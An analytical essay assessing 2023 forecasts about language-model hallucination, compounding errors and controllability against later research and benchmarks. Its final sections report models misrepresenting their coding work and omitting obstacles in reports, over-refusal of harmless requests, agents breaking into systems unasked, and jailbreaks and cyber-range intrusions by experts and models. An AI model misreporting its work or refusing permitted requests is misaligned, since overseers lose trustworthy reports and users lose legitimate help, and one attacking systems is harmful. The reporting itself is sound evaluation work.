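The proof relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Training on text prediction pushes a model toward calibration, because a model with skewed probabilities predicts text less well.

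They then considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Some arbitrary facts will be missing from the training text, however much of it there is. To estimate how many, they used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a species she has never seen is about 20 percent. In the same way, if 20 percent of the arbitrary facts in the training text appear only once, about 20 percent of the arbitrary facts in new text will be missing from it.

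A calibrated model imitates fresh text, so about 20 percent of the arbitrary statements it produces must also be absent from its training data. But the model has no way to separate the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. For example, Wilkins could have eaten thousands of other lunches. Nearly all of that 20 percent will therefore be false.

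The simplest version of the result, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is:

hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a once-only share of 20 percent and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms add up to less than one percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 19 percent of the time. For a model miscalibrated by 15 points, the minimum would be about 4 percent, and at 20 points it would be zero.

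Kalai and Vempala assumed that the training text contains no false statements, that each document has at most one arbitrary fact, and that nobody prompts the model. Relaxing these assumptions would mostly make hallucination more likely. They also assumed that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later mathematical paper, points out that their bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough, unless a further assumption is made about the probabilities of unseen facts.

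The easiest way to escape the bound is to give up calibration. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is asked what a stranger ate for lunch imitates the web poorly, since people seldom write that there, but it is a better assistant. Post-training also seems to reduce calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and much less so after reinforcement learning.

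The bound also doesn't explain the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala argued that references to books and articles usually appear many times in a large corpus, on authors' websites and in several indexes, so there is no statistical reason a model must invent them. The same is probably true of most published court cases. They found no statistical reason for arithmetic mistakes either, since a model can learn the rules. These errors must have other causes, such as a model too small to store everything it has read. Better training or a different architecture might remove them.

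### Why training leaves the guessing in

Two years later Kalai, by then at OpenAI, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

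Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognizing them. Take a collection in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and use the language model as a judge. If it gives a statement more than a certain probability, count this as a verdict of "valid". The threshold is 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Suppose that the model wrongly passes 30 percent of the errors. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 30 percent of what the model writes. Errors are only half of the collection, so these mistakes add 15 points to the judge's failure rate, which is where the 2 in the final formula comes from:

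error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's failure rate) − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

The judge can also fail by rejecting valid statements because the model gives them a low probability. If real text often contains such statements, a calibrated model must write low-probability statements equally often, and most of those will be errors.

For any person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can't recognize the right date, so it can't reliably write it either. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

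Kalai and colleagues attributed these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, not to writing one word at a time, which people also do when they speak. A system that produced whole paragraphs at once would be subject to the same bound. This counts against LeCun's view that auto-regressive generation causes the errors, although auto-regression may still add errors of its own.

They also concluded that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Such a program would have little use, but it shows that the remaining problem is getting a model to abstain when it should while still being useful.

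They argued that post-training had not solved this problem because of how developers' tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right can expect 0.3 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing always scores better on average. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine were scored this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for abstaining. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses instead of abstaining.

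As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is one point at a target of 50 percent, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and nine points at 90 percent. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points for answering at the 50 percent target, but 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 at the 90 percent target, so it should abstain at the higher target.

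The explanation is plausible and fits the behavior of o3 and GPT-5, which became more accurate without abstaining more often. But Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training two models under different scoring rules. Public tests also differ from the rewards used in training, and raters who prefer confident answers could also discourage abstaining.

The industry has adopted part of the remedy. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis was counting AA-Omniscience toward its main ranking of models, which is widely followed, so guessing could lower a developer's position. Gemini 4's low rates came soon afterward. We would expect this if the theory is right, but Google may have had other reasons for making its models more cautious, such as complaints from customers.

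Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess if it turns up nothing and the grading still rewards guesses. Search also doesn't help with a task such as counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute that kind of error to a poor model, and a better model can correct it.

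### The theorem that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) made the much stronger claim that nobody can eliminate hallucination from any language model, whatever its architecture, training or data.

Their proof uses diagonalization, the method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are three chatbots and three questions. The right answer to the first question is defined as something other than the first chatbot's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second chatbot's answer, and likewise for the third. Every chatbot is then wrong about at least one question. The construction also works for the endless list of possible chatbots, because the list of possible questions is endless too. With a small change, it makes every chatbot wrong about infinitely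 many questions.

The proof is valid, but it depends on letting the prover choose the truth after seeing the program's answers. Facts such as the capital of France don't depend on what a chatbot replies. The theorem shows that no program can be right in every imaginable world, but it doesn't rule out a program that is reliable in this one. Xu and colleagues replied that their formal world is part of the real one, since the real world includes problems that no program can solve. That is true, but few people ask a chatbot to solve such problems.

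The paper defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the single correct output, on even one question. This covers failures that few people would describe as making things up. One of the paper's examples is listing every string of *n* characters that uses only two letters. For *n* = 20 there are more than a million such strings, and a chatbot that stops halfway would count as hallucinating even though it invented nothing.

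The theorem also doesn't establish how often errors occur. A chatbot that was wrong only about questions longer than a million words would be wrong about infinitely many questions, but no user would ever notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same objection to such proofs.

Xu and colleagues acknowledged two ways around their result. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but if it answers even one question outside its training data, it will be wrong in some imaginable world. The theorem also assumes that a model learns about the world only from examples of questions and answers, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that consults a database or search engine. The researchers thought such aids might be effective but weren't sure how well they would scale.

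The theorem doesn't support either Bender, who called hallucination unfixable, or LeCun. It applies to every computer program that learns from examples to answer questions, so it would also apply to the systems LeCun wants to build in place of language models. If it proved that language models are unsuitable for answering questions, it would prove the same about those systems.

### What the developers forecast

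The Associated Press story that quoted Bender's statement also quoted more hopeful people. Their claims, like the critics', should be specific enough to be proven wrong.

Sam Altman made the boldest forecast on a visit to New Delhi in June 2023. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, was worried about hallucinated ingredients and asked him a question. According to O'Brien, Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these".

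His deadline therefore fell between December 2024 and June 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as its predecessor on questions about people. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that hallucinations "continue to plague the field". The forecast that people would stop talking about the problem was wrong.

The forecast of a large improvement is harder to judge, because Altman named no measure and nobody tested the chatbots of June 2023 on AA-Omniscience. His company's models did get much better eventually. On the benchmark's original questions, GPT-5 scored about −10 net in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra led all models with 44 in September 2026. If that counts as "a much, much better place", Altman was right about the direction but more than a year too early. His joke in New Delhi that he probably trusted ChatGPT's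 answers less than anybody on Earth was more useful advice to his audience than the forecast.

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was more careful. She told O'Brien that models are designed to predict the next word, "and so there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". Her claim that errors would persist has held, but it was nearly impossible to get wrong, since any rate above zero would confirm it. Bender, one of the industry's best-known critics, gave much the same reason for her own claim. She and Amodei mostly disagreed about whether the product was still worth selling.

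Shane Orlick, who ran Jasper, a company that sells AI writing tools to marketers, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave his customers ideas. He didn't know whether the models would ever be perfect but expected them to "continue to get better and better over time". They have improved over three years, with setbacks such as o3. His prediction was about as safe as Marcus's forecast that errors would persist, so neither man should get much credit for being right.

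Bill Gates wrote in July 2023 that, over time, AI models "can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction". He gave no date, so the forecast could not yet have failed, but the results for Gemini 4 Carbon are some evidence for it. Out of every 100 questions, it didn't get about 41 right, but it gave a wrong answer to only about 5 of those. To do that, a model has to distinguish fairly well between what it has learned and what it hasn't. It doesn't have to distinguish whether what it learned was true, so a model trained on a popular myth could still repeat it as fact.

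## Do errors compound with every word, as LeCun argued?

Language models do fail more often as tasks get longer, and their success rate often declines much as LeCun's formula predicts. But the formula doesn't rule out the error rate continuing to fall. It has fallen far enough since 2023 for the best models to finish tasks hundreds of times longer than GPT-4 could. Much of the improvement seems to have come from training models to reason in writing and use tools. Whether that counts as the redesign LeCun demanded depends on how one defines an auto-regressive language model.

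### The formula and what it leaves open

LeCun drew all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers taking up a small part of it. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer out of that part, and that an answer never gets back in. The answer is still correct after one token with probability 1 − e, after two with probability (1 − e)², and after *n* tokens with probability

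P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, has a 37 percent chance of being correct. At 10,000 tokens the chance is about 0.005 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on four assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token; errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely; the model never corrects a mistake; and every token matters equally. When LeCun reused the slide in 2025, he added only the independence condition.

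The same formula also shows how much a lower error rate helps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with similar assumptions and solved for the length at which a model's chance of success has dropped to *s*:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model has a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error if e is 0.01, 693 steps if e is 0.001, and 6,931 steps if e is 0.0001. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy therefore lets the model work ten times as long, though the gain looks small on a short test. A model with an error rate of one in a million would get a 10,000-token answer right 99 percent of the time. To show that the problem is "not fixable", LeCun needed to show that e can't fall that low, and his formula doesn't do that.

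### Changing one assumption at a time

The figures below all start from an average error rate of 0.001 per token.

| What changes | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (LeCun's formula) | 37% | 0.005% |
| Only 5% of tokens matter | 95% | 61% |
| Only 5% matter, and every error falls on one of them | 36% | 0.004% |
| The model repairs nine errors in ten | 90% | 37% |
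| Every error falls on the hardest tenth of questions | 90% | 90% |
| The error rate doubles after 500 tokens | 22% | almost 0 |

The idea that few tokens matter comes from *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a 2025 paper by Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, who put the share at 5 to 10 percent and have since revised the paper. One study they cite found that about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. The rest mostly follow from grammar and nearby words, and Arbuzov and colleagues argue that these get easier to predict as the text gets longer. If errors are equally likely at every token and only 5 percent of tokens matter, a 1,000-token answer has just 50 chances to go wrong and will be right 95 percent of the time.

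This reply is weaker than it looks. LeCun defined e as the chance that a token makes the answer wrong, so it already excludes harmless slips. The tokens that matter are also likely to be harder to get right, and Arbuzov and colleagues themselves assume a higher error rate for them. If all the errors fall on those 50 tokens, the answer is right 36 percent of the time, almost exactly as LeCun calculated. Dependence on distant context also isn't a good measure of a token's importance. A model can get the last digit of the year Columbus died wrong, even though that digit may not depend on anything a page earlier.

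Arbuzov and colleagues make a better argument. The number of important tokens may grow more slowly than the length of the answer. A report of 10,000 tokens may involve only a few more real decisions than one of 1,000, and once the number of decisions stops growing, so does the risk. That is plausible for an essay but not for a long calculation, where every step counts. It is also still a hypothesis, assembled from other people's findings, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

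The assumption that errors are independent is the easiest to reject, but dropping it can raise or lower the predicted accuracy. If a model never errs on nine questions in ten and errs at a rate of 0.01 per token on the tenth, its average error rate is still 0.001, but it gets 90 percent of its answers right whether they are 1,000 or 10,000 tokens long.

One error can lead to more. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo had three small models multiply numbers such as 592 and 392. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (2 × 2 = 4), so mistakes earlier in the answer shouldn't affect it, but they did. On five-digit problems, Llama 2-13B gave the right last digit an average probability of 0.13 when it had to write the whole product itself, and 0.43 when the researchers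 supplied the other digits correctly. They suspected that once a model starts writing a wrong answer, it tends to continue with a wrong answer.

Sinha and colleagues found the same effect over longer stretches. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning in writing, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, and the models' error rate per turn rose as they went on. LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, so for these models it was, if anything, too optimistic. To find out why the rate rose, the researchers replaced the models' earlier totals with made-up ones that contained more or fewer mistakes. The models did worse at turn 100 when the earlier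 totals contained more mistakes, and bigger models were no less susceptible.

### The work LeCun cites

LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got only 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on but failed on bigger ones, even when the training examples showed the working.

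Dziri and colleagues backed this up with two theorems, one of which allows for recovery. Suppose a model repeats a step many times, gets each step wrong with probability ε, and returns from a wrong result to a right one with probability at most *c*. As the number of steps grows, the most its success rate can be approaches

c / (c + ε)

If c is a hundredth of ε, this limit is about 1 percent, and LeCun's conclusion holds in practice. But if ε is 0.001 and c is 0.05, the limit is 98 percent, no matter how long the task is.

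Whether errors compound therefore depends on c, how often the model recovers from them. Dziri and colleagues argued that c is normally tiny, because someone who carries a wrong number through a calculation gets the right result only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never rechecks its work, but if a model does, c depends on how good it is at checking and could be large.

They were also more cautious than LeCun, writing that such models could be inherently limited "out-of-the-box" and recommending the addition of planning modules or methods that improve a draft in several passes. Their theorems apply to any system that makes occasional errors and seldom recovers, so a planning system of the kind LeCun wants would also need a way to recover from its errors.

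### Longer reasoning, fewer errors

LeCun's formula implies that every additional token makes an answer less likely to be right. The writer Gwern, whom Arbuzov and colleagues cite, objected in 2023 that models can correct themselves partway through. If a model writes down a wrong estimate, then checks and replaces it, the extra tokens have made its answer more likely to be right.

Reasoning models now do this on a large scale. In the running-total test, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. R1 writes far more tokens than V3 before answering, so by LeCun's formula it should have done worse. Earlier mistakes in the record also no longer caused new ones in the reasoning models. Even if LeCun's assumptions held, a 50 percent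 chance of completing 2,100 steps would imply an error rate of only about 1 in 3,000 per step.

Keeping a running total is a very simple task, though, and each step has one right answer. The test shows that errors don't have to accumulate over a long task, but it doesn't show that a model can write a long essay without getting a fact wrong.

A better argument for LeCun's view is that a model trained only on text by people has seen few examples of its own kind of mistake, so after making one it is more likely to make another. This problem, called exposure bias, is a good reason to expect errors to compound in base models. It applies much less to models that have been through reinforcement learning, because they are trained on their own output, mistakes included, and rewarded for reaching the right answer in the end. LeCun's slides recommended abandoning reinforcement learning for most purposes.

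Majumdar (2026) makes the most developed recent case for exponential decay in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. Majumdar proved that if every token has at least a fixed chance of introducing an unacceptable error, the probability of an acceptable answer shrinks at least exponentially with length. Paraphrases don't count as errors, so the proof avoids the objection that most slips are harmless. But it assumes that later text never undoes an earlier error, and Gwern and other critics of LeCun reject that assumption.

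Majumdar also showed that a checker slows the decay if it can find and correct an error before the model continues, and argued that this works far better for code than for poetry. A program can find a missing bracket soon after the model leaves it out, but whether a line suits a poem may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet. If this is right, LeCun's formula could still describe some kinds of writing fairly well long after it stopped describing programming.

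### Success still falls as tasks get longer

The best evidence for LeCun comes from AI agents, models that do tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, times how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's 50 percent horizon, the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

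Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Such a model is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Under it, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Ord tentatively inferred that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

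*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an experiment with 10,664 trials in which the researchers varied the length of the tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve with a constant failure rate fitted the results better than the other two types of curve they compared. In most of the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

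Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. For every model, the failure rate seemed to decline as a task went on, a result Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A declining rate would mean that agents do better on very long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts, and worse on short ones.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the decline in the failure rate may be an illusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent completes 90 percent of the easy one-hour tasks and 10 percent of the hard ones, or 50 percent overall. If its failure rate stays constant within each task, it completes 81 percent of the easy two-hour tasks and 1 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall. If all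 tasks were equally hard, a constant failure rate would give 25 percent. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the agent's failure rate fell during the task.

Giving the agent each task twice helps distinguish the two explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds both times on 41 percent of one-hour tasks, which is exactly its success rate on two-hour tasks. If its failure rate rose during a task, it would succeed in both attempts at a one-hour task more often than in a single attempt at a two-hour task.

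Zhao found signs of such a rise in the five most advanced models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The same pattern could arise if human time only loosely measures a task's difficulty. So nobody yet knows whether agents' errors compound faster or more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts.

Errors compound far more slowly than they used to. METR gave GPT-4 a 50 percent horizon of 3.5 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and in May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If failure rates are roughly constant within a task, GPT-4 had about an 18 percent chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, and Mythos Preview has at most about a 0.07 percent chance. Better recovery probably accounts for some of the difference. In failed attempts that METR examined for *Measuring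 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an early version of GPT-4 was more likely to repeat an action that hadn't worked, while a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The original set also contains only tasks that a program can score, and METR found that agents struggled in messier settings where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

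A 50 percent chance of success is also a low standard. In METR's 2025 results, a model could do tasks with 80 percent reliability only if they were four to six times shorter. The data are too thin to estimate the task length for 99 percent reliability. If Ord's constant rate were right, a model with a 16-hour horizon could do tasks of about 14 minutes with 99 percent reliability. On the curve that replaced it, with the failure rate declining at a typical speed, the figure would be under a minute. Ord concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain", so a 16-hour horizon offers little assurance to someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100.

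People also do worse on longer tasks, so the decline isn't unique to auto-regressive models. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. If their failure rate per hour had been constant, they would have succeeded only about 0.4 percent of the time at 12 hours. Ord's paper gives this figure as 6.25 percent, apparently by mistake. The slower decline might mean that people recover from mistakes better than agents do, or only that METR's sample mixed people of different ability.

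### Did it take a new architecture?

LeCun used "major redesign" to mean a system that plans its actions with a learned model of the world, and he advised researchers to abandon generative models. Marcus also wanted new architectures but was less specific.

R1 has the same architecture as V3 and still writes one token after another, so it is not such a redesign. DeepSeek produced the difference between them by further training. LeCun also objected that auto-regressive models perform a fixed number of computing steps between input and output. That is true of each token, but a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers goes through those steps 5,000 times, so it can do more work on a harder problem.

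Developers have also combined models with other software. A search engine supplies facts that a model would otherwise have to recall, which lowers e. If the model writes a short program and has a computer run it, one exact operation can replace hundreds of tokens of arithmetic, which lowers n. Automatic tests catch mistakes while the model can still correct them. Developers can also have a model work through a problem several times and keep the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of voting raised a model's score on grade-school math problems by 17.9 points without retraining. Voting can't help when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

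Whether the results are still auto-regressive language models depends partly on the definition. LeCun's own slides describe such models as producing one token after another. Reasoning models fit that description, and so do models that use a search engine, because they request a search by writing tokens and receive the results as more text. On this reading, LeCun was wrong that the problem needed a major redesign. He also can't easily give the tools all the credit, because he had listed using search engines and calculators among the things such models were not good for.

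LeCun named ChatGPT as an example of an auto-regressive language model, and he claimed in 2023 that human feedback could not fix such models. His argument would hold up better if the term meant a model trained only to predict text, because reinforcement learning contributed so much to the later improvement. But that definition would exclude ChatGPT. It would also make his claim about human feedback meaningless, since a model trained on human feedback would no longer fit the definition.

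LeCun was largely right about models that have to answer at once, with no room to reason or revise. V3's failure at four steps is an example. But in 2023 Dziri and colleagues had already tested models that wrote out their working, so by his 2024 lecture this criticism applied only to a narrow case. "Doomed" was a strong word for a fault that developers could reduce by letting the model write more.

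One can also judge the whole product and call a language model with a search engine, a code interpreter and automatic tests a hybrid system. That view supports Marcus's predictions more than LeCun's. Marcus had forecast a move from pure scaling to such combinations, and a code interpreter, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, is the kind of tool he had in mind. It gives less support to his call for "genuinely new architectures", because an ordinary language model usually writes the code and decides when to run it. Outsiders can't yet tell how far that is still true of models with secret designs, such as GPT-6 Astra.

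## Can developers now control what chatbots say and do?

Developers can now make chatbots follow ordinary instructions much more reliably than Marcus expected, including on long jobs that involve using other software. OpenAI has also reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in the same model. But determined attackers still get past the safeguards of many models, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems that nobody had told them to access.

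Controllability is how far developers can make a model do what they specify and nothing they forbid, including under pressure from users. It has at least four parts. For example, an assistant that handles a company's email should send the message its user asked for to the right person. It should agree to write a stern letter to a late payer but refuse to write a blackmail note. It should ignore instructions addressed to it in a stranger's email. And it should not open the director's mailbox just because the information it needs is there. An assistant could do well at one of these and badly at the others, so claims about control need a separate score for each.

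### Operating other programs

Marcus forecast that GPT-4 would not connect reliably to other software because he expected it to lack a reliable internal picture of its subject that outside programmers could use, and to too often misunderstand what the user wanted.

Programmers got around the first obstacle without removing it. They give the model a list of actions that another program can perform, with the details each action needs. A calendar might offer "create event", which needs a title, a date and a time. The model writes a request in that form, and ordinary code checks the form, performs the action and returns the result to the model as text. Nobody has to look inside the model. But the code will catch only a missing date, not a wrong one, so it still matters whether the model understood the user.

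The best evidence that models can now operate other software for hours comes from a security test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network that it had hardened against intruders. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The models designed experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

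The result is weaker evidence about the defenses of real companies, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was fighting back, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But none of this would have helped a model that couldn't operate a computer. A more relevant limitation is that an agent can retry a failed command when hacking, while other work can involve mistakes it can't undo, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

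Models' reports on their own work are less dependable than the work itself. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely not to mention that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Later models have not improved in every respect. OpenAI admitted that its GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles" in their reports than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a company's software relies on the model to report whether last night's backup worked, such an omission could do as much damage as a failed backup.

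Marcus was roughly right about GPT-4, judging by its short time horizon in METR's tests. By late 2026 his forecast no longer described the best models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the two models for programming, operating a computer and use inside other companies' software. Marcus had predicted that problems would persist in particular models, so later progress doesn't refute his forecast. It does count against his explanation, because developers never gave programmers the accessible world model he thought they would need.

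### Refusing the right requests and only those

Marcus also predicted that guardrails would "teeter" between too weak and too strong. Suppose a chatbot scores each request from 0 to 10 for danger and refuses anything above 6. If too many harmful requests get through, the developer can lower the limit to 4, but the chatbot will also refuse more nurses who ask about overdoses. If the developer changes only the limit, reducing one kind of error increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to make the chatbot better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or let it respond in ways other than answering fully or refusing.

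OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 to refuse requests it judged harmful. For GPT-5, it switched to "safe completions", which trains the model to give the most helpful answer that the safety rules allow, based on the safety of the answer instead of the user's intentions. For example, the chatbot can tell anyone who asks about dangerous combinations of cleaning products which ones to keep apart and when to call a doctor. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer than o3, especially on questions that could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose.

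GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved again in both safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, was more helpful with legitimate ones, and added fewer needless or judgmental warnings. OpenAI ran these tests itself and judged the answers by its own policies, so an outside check would be valuable.

Outside researchers usually test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with two sets of prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, for instance, has sensitive but harmless prompts that a model should answer and toxic prompts that it should refuse.

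In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version of this idea to biology. They wrote 141 prompts in groups of three that shared a task and differed only in biological risk. In May 2026 they gave the prompts to 19 leading models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of 15 prompts that every model should have refused.

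A model can therefore have a low refusal rate because it distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones, or because it answers nearly everything. Weidener and colleagues also calculate a fairer score by subtracting a model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its refusal rate on the dangerous ones. A model that refuses 90 percent of the dangerous prompts and 80 percent of the harmless ones scores only 10 points. One that refuses 60 percent and 5 percent scores 55, though it answers more of the dangerous prompts. The very wide range in refusal rates suggests that developers can make a model about as cautious as they like, but have much more trouble getting it to refuse the right prompts.

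*Health-ORSC-Bench*, a test with 31,920 harmless but sensitive questions about health, also found that safety-focused models often refused up to 80 percent of the hardest ones. The bioengineer Patrick Boyle, quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, described his daily experience with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 systems in which safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the systems from safest to least safe also ranked them from most to least likely to refuse harmless requests.

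That correlation doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about Astra, because better training may improve the trade-off from year to year even if most developers may face much the same one at any given time. But Weidener and colleagues ran their test four months before Astra's release, so their results can't confirm the claim either. The size of any gain also depends on how it is measured. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open models, warned that over-refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts and judge. It used two language models from different families as judges because such judges disagree about borderline answers.

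People also disagree about borderline requests. *Blind Refusal* tested whether models would help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to do so. The models often refused. An ordinary over-refusal test would not count such requests as harmless, because they involve breaking a rule, but many people would think a tenant facing an absurd rule deserves some help.

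OpenAI has continued to report both improvements and declines in its safeguards. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI attributed partly to grading errors and partly to a real decline on requests for illicit help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity safeguards so that they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It conceded that this could "create friction for benign users" and let them retry their prompts on a less capable model. In November 2026, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests because the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

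Marcus's forecast about guardrails has therefore held up well, and for longer than the period it covered. He did not claim that reducing one of the two errors must always increase the other, a claim that would be wrong.

### Resisting people who attack the safeguards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had broken through the safeguards of every system it had tested. But this had become much harder. Of two models released six months apart, the newer one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

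Davies found that this resistance was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, but getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, presumably because developers had worked hardest on the most dangerous subjects. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies concluded that the gains came from engineering effort rather than greater intelligence. Marcus and LeCun were therefore right that scale alone would not make models controllable. But LeCun had also ruled out fine-tuning as a solution, which is hard to reconcile with a fortyfold gain in models that were still auto-regressive.

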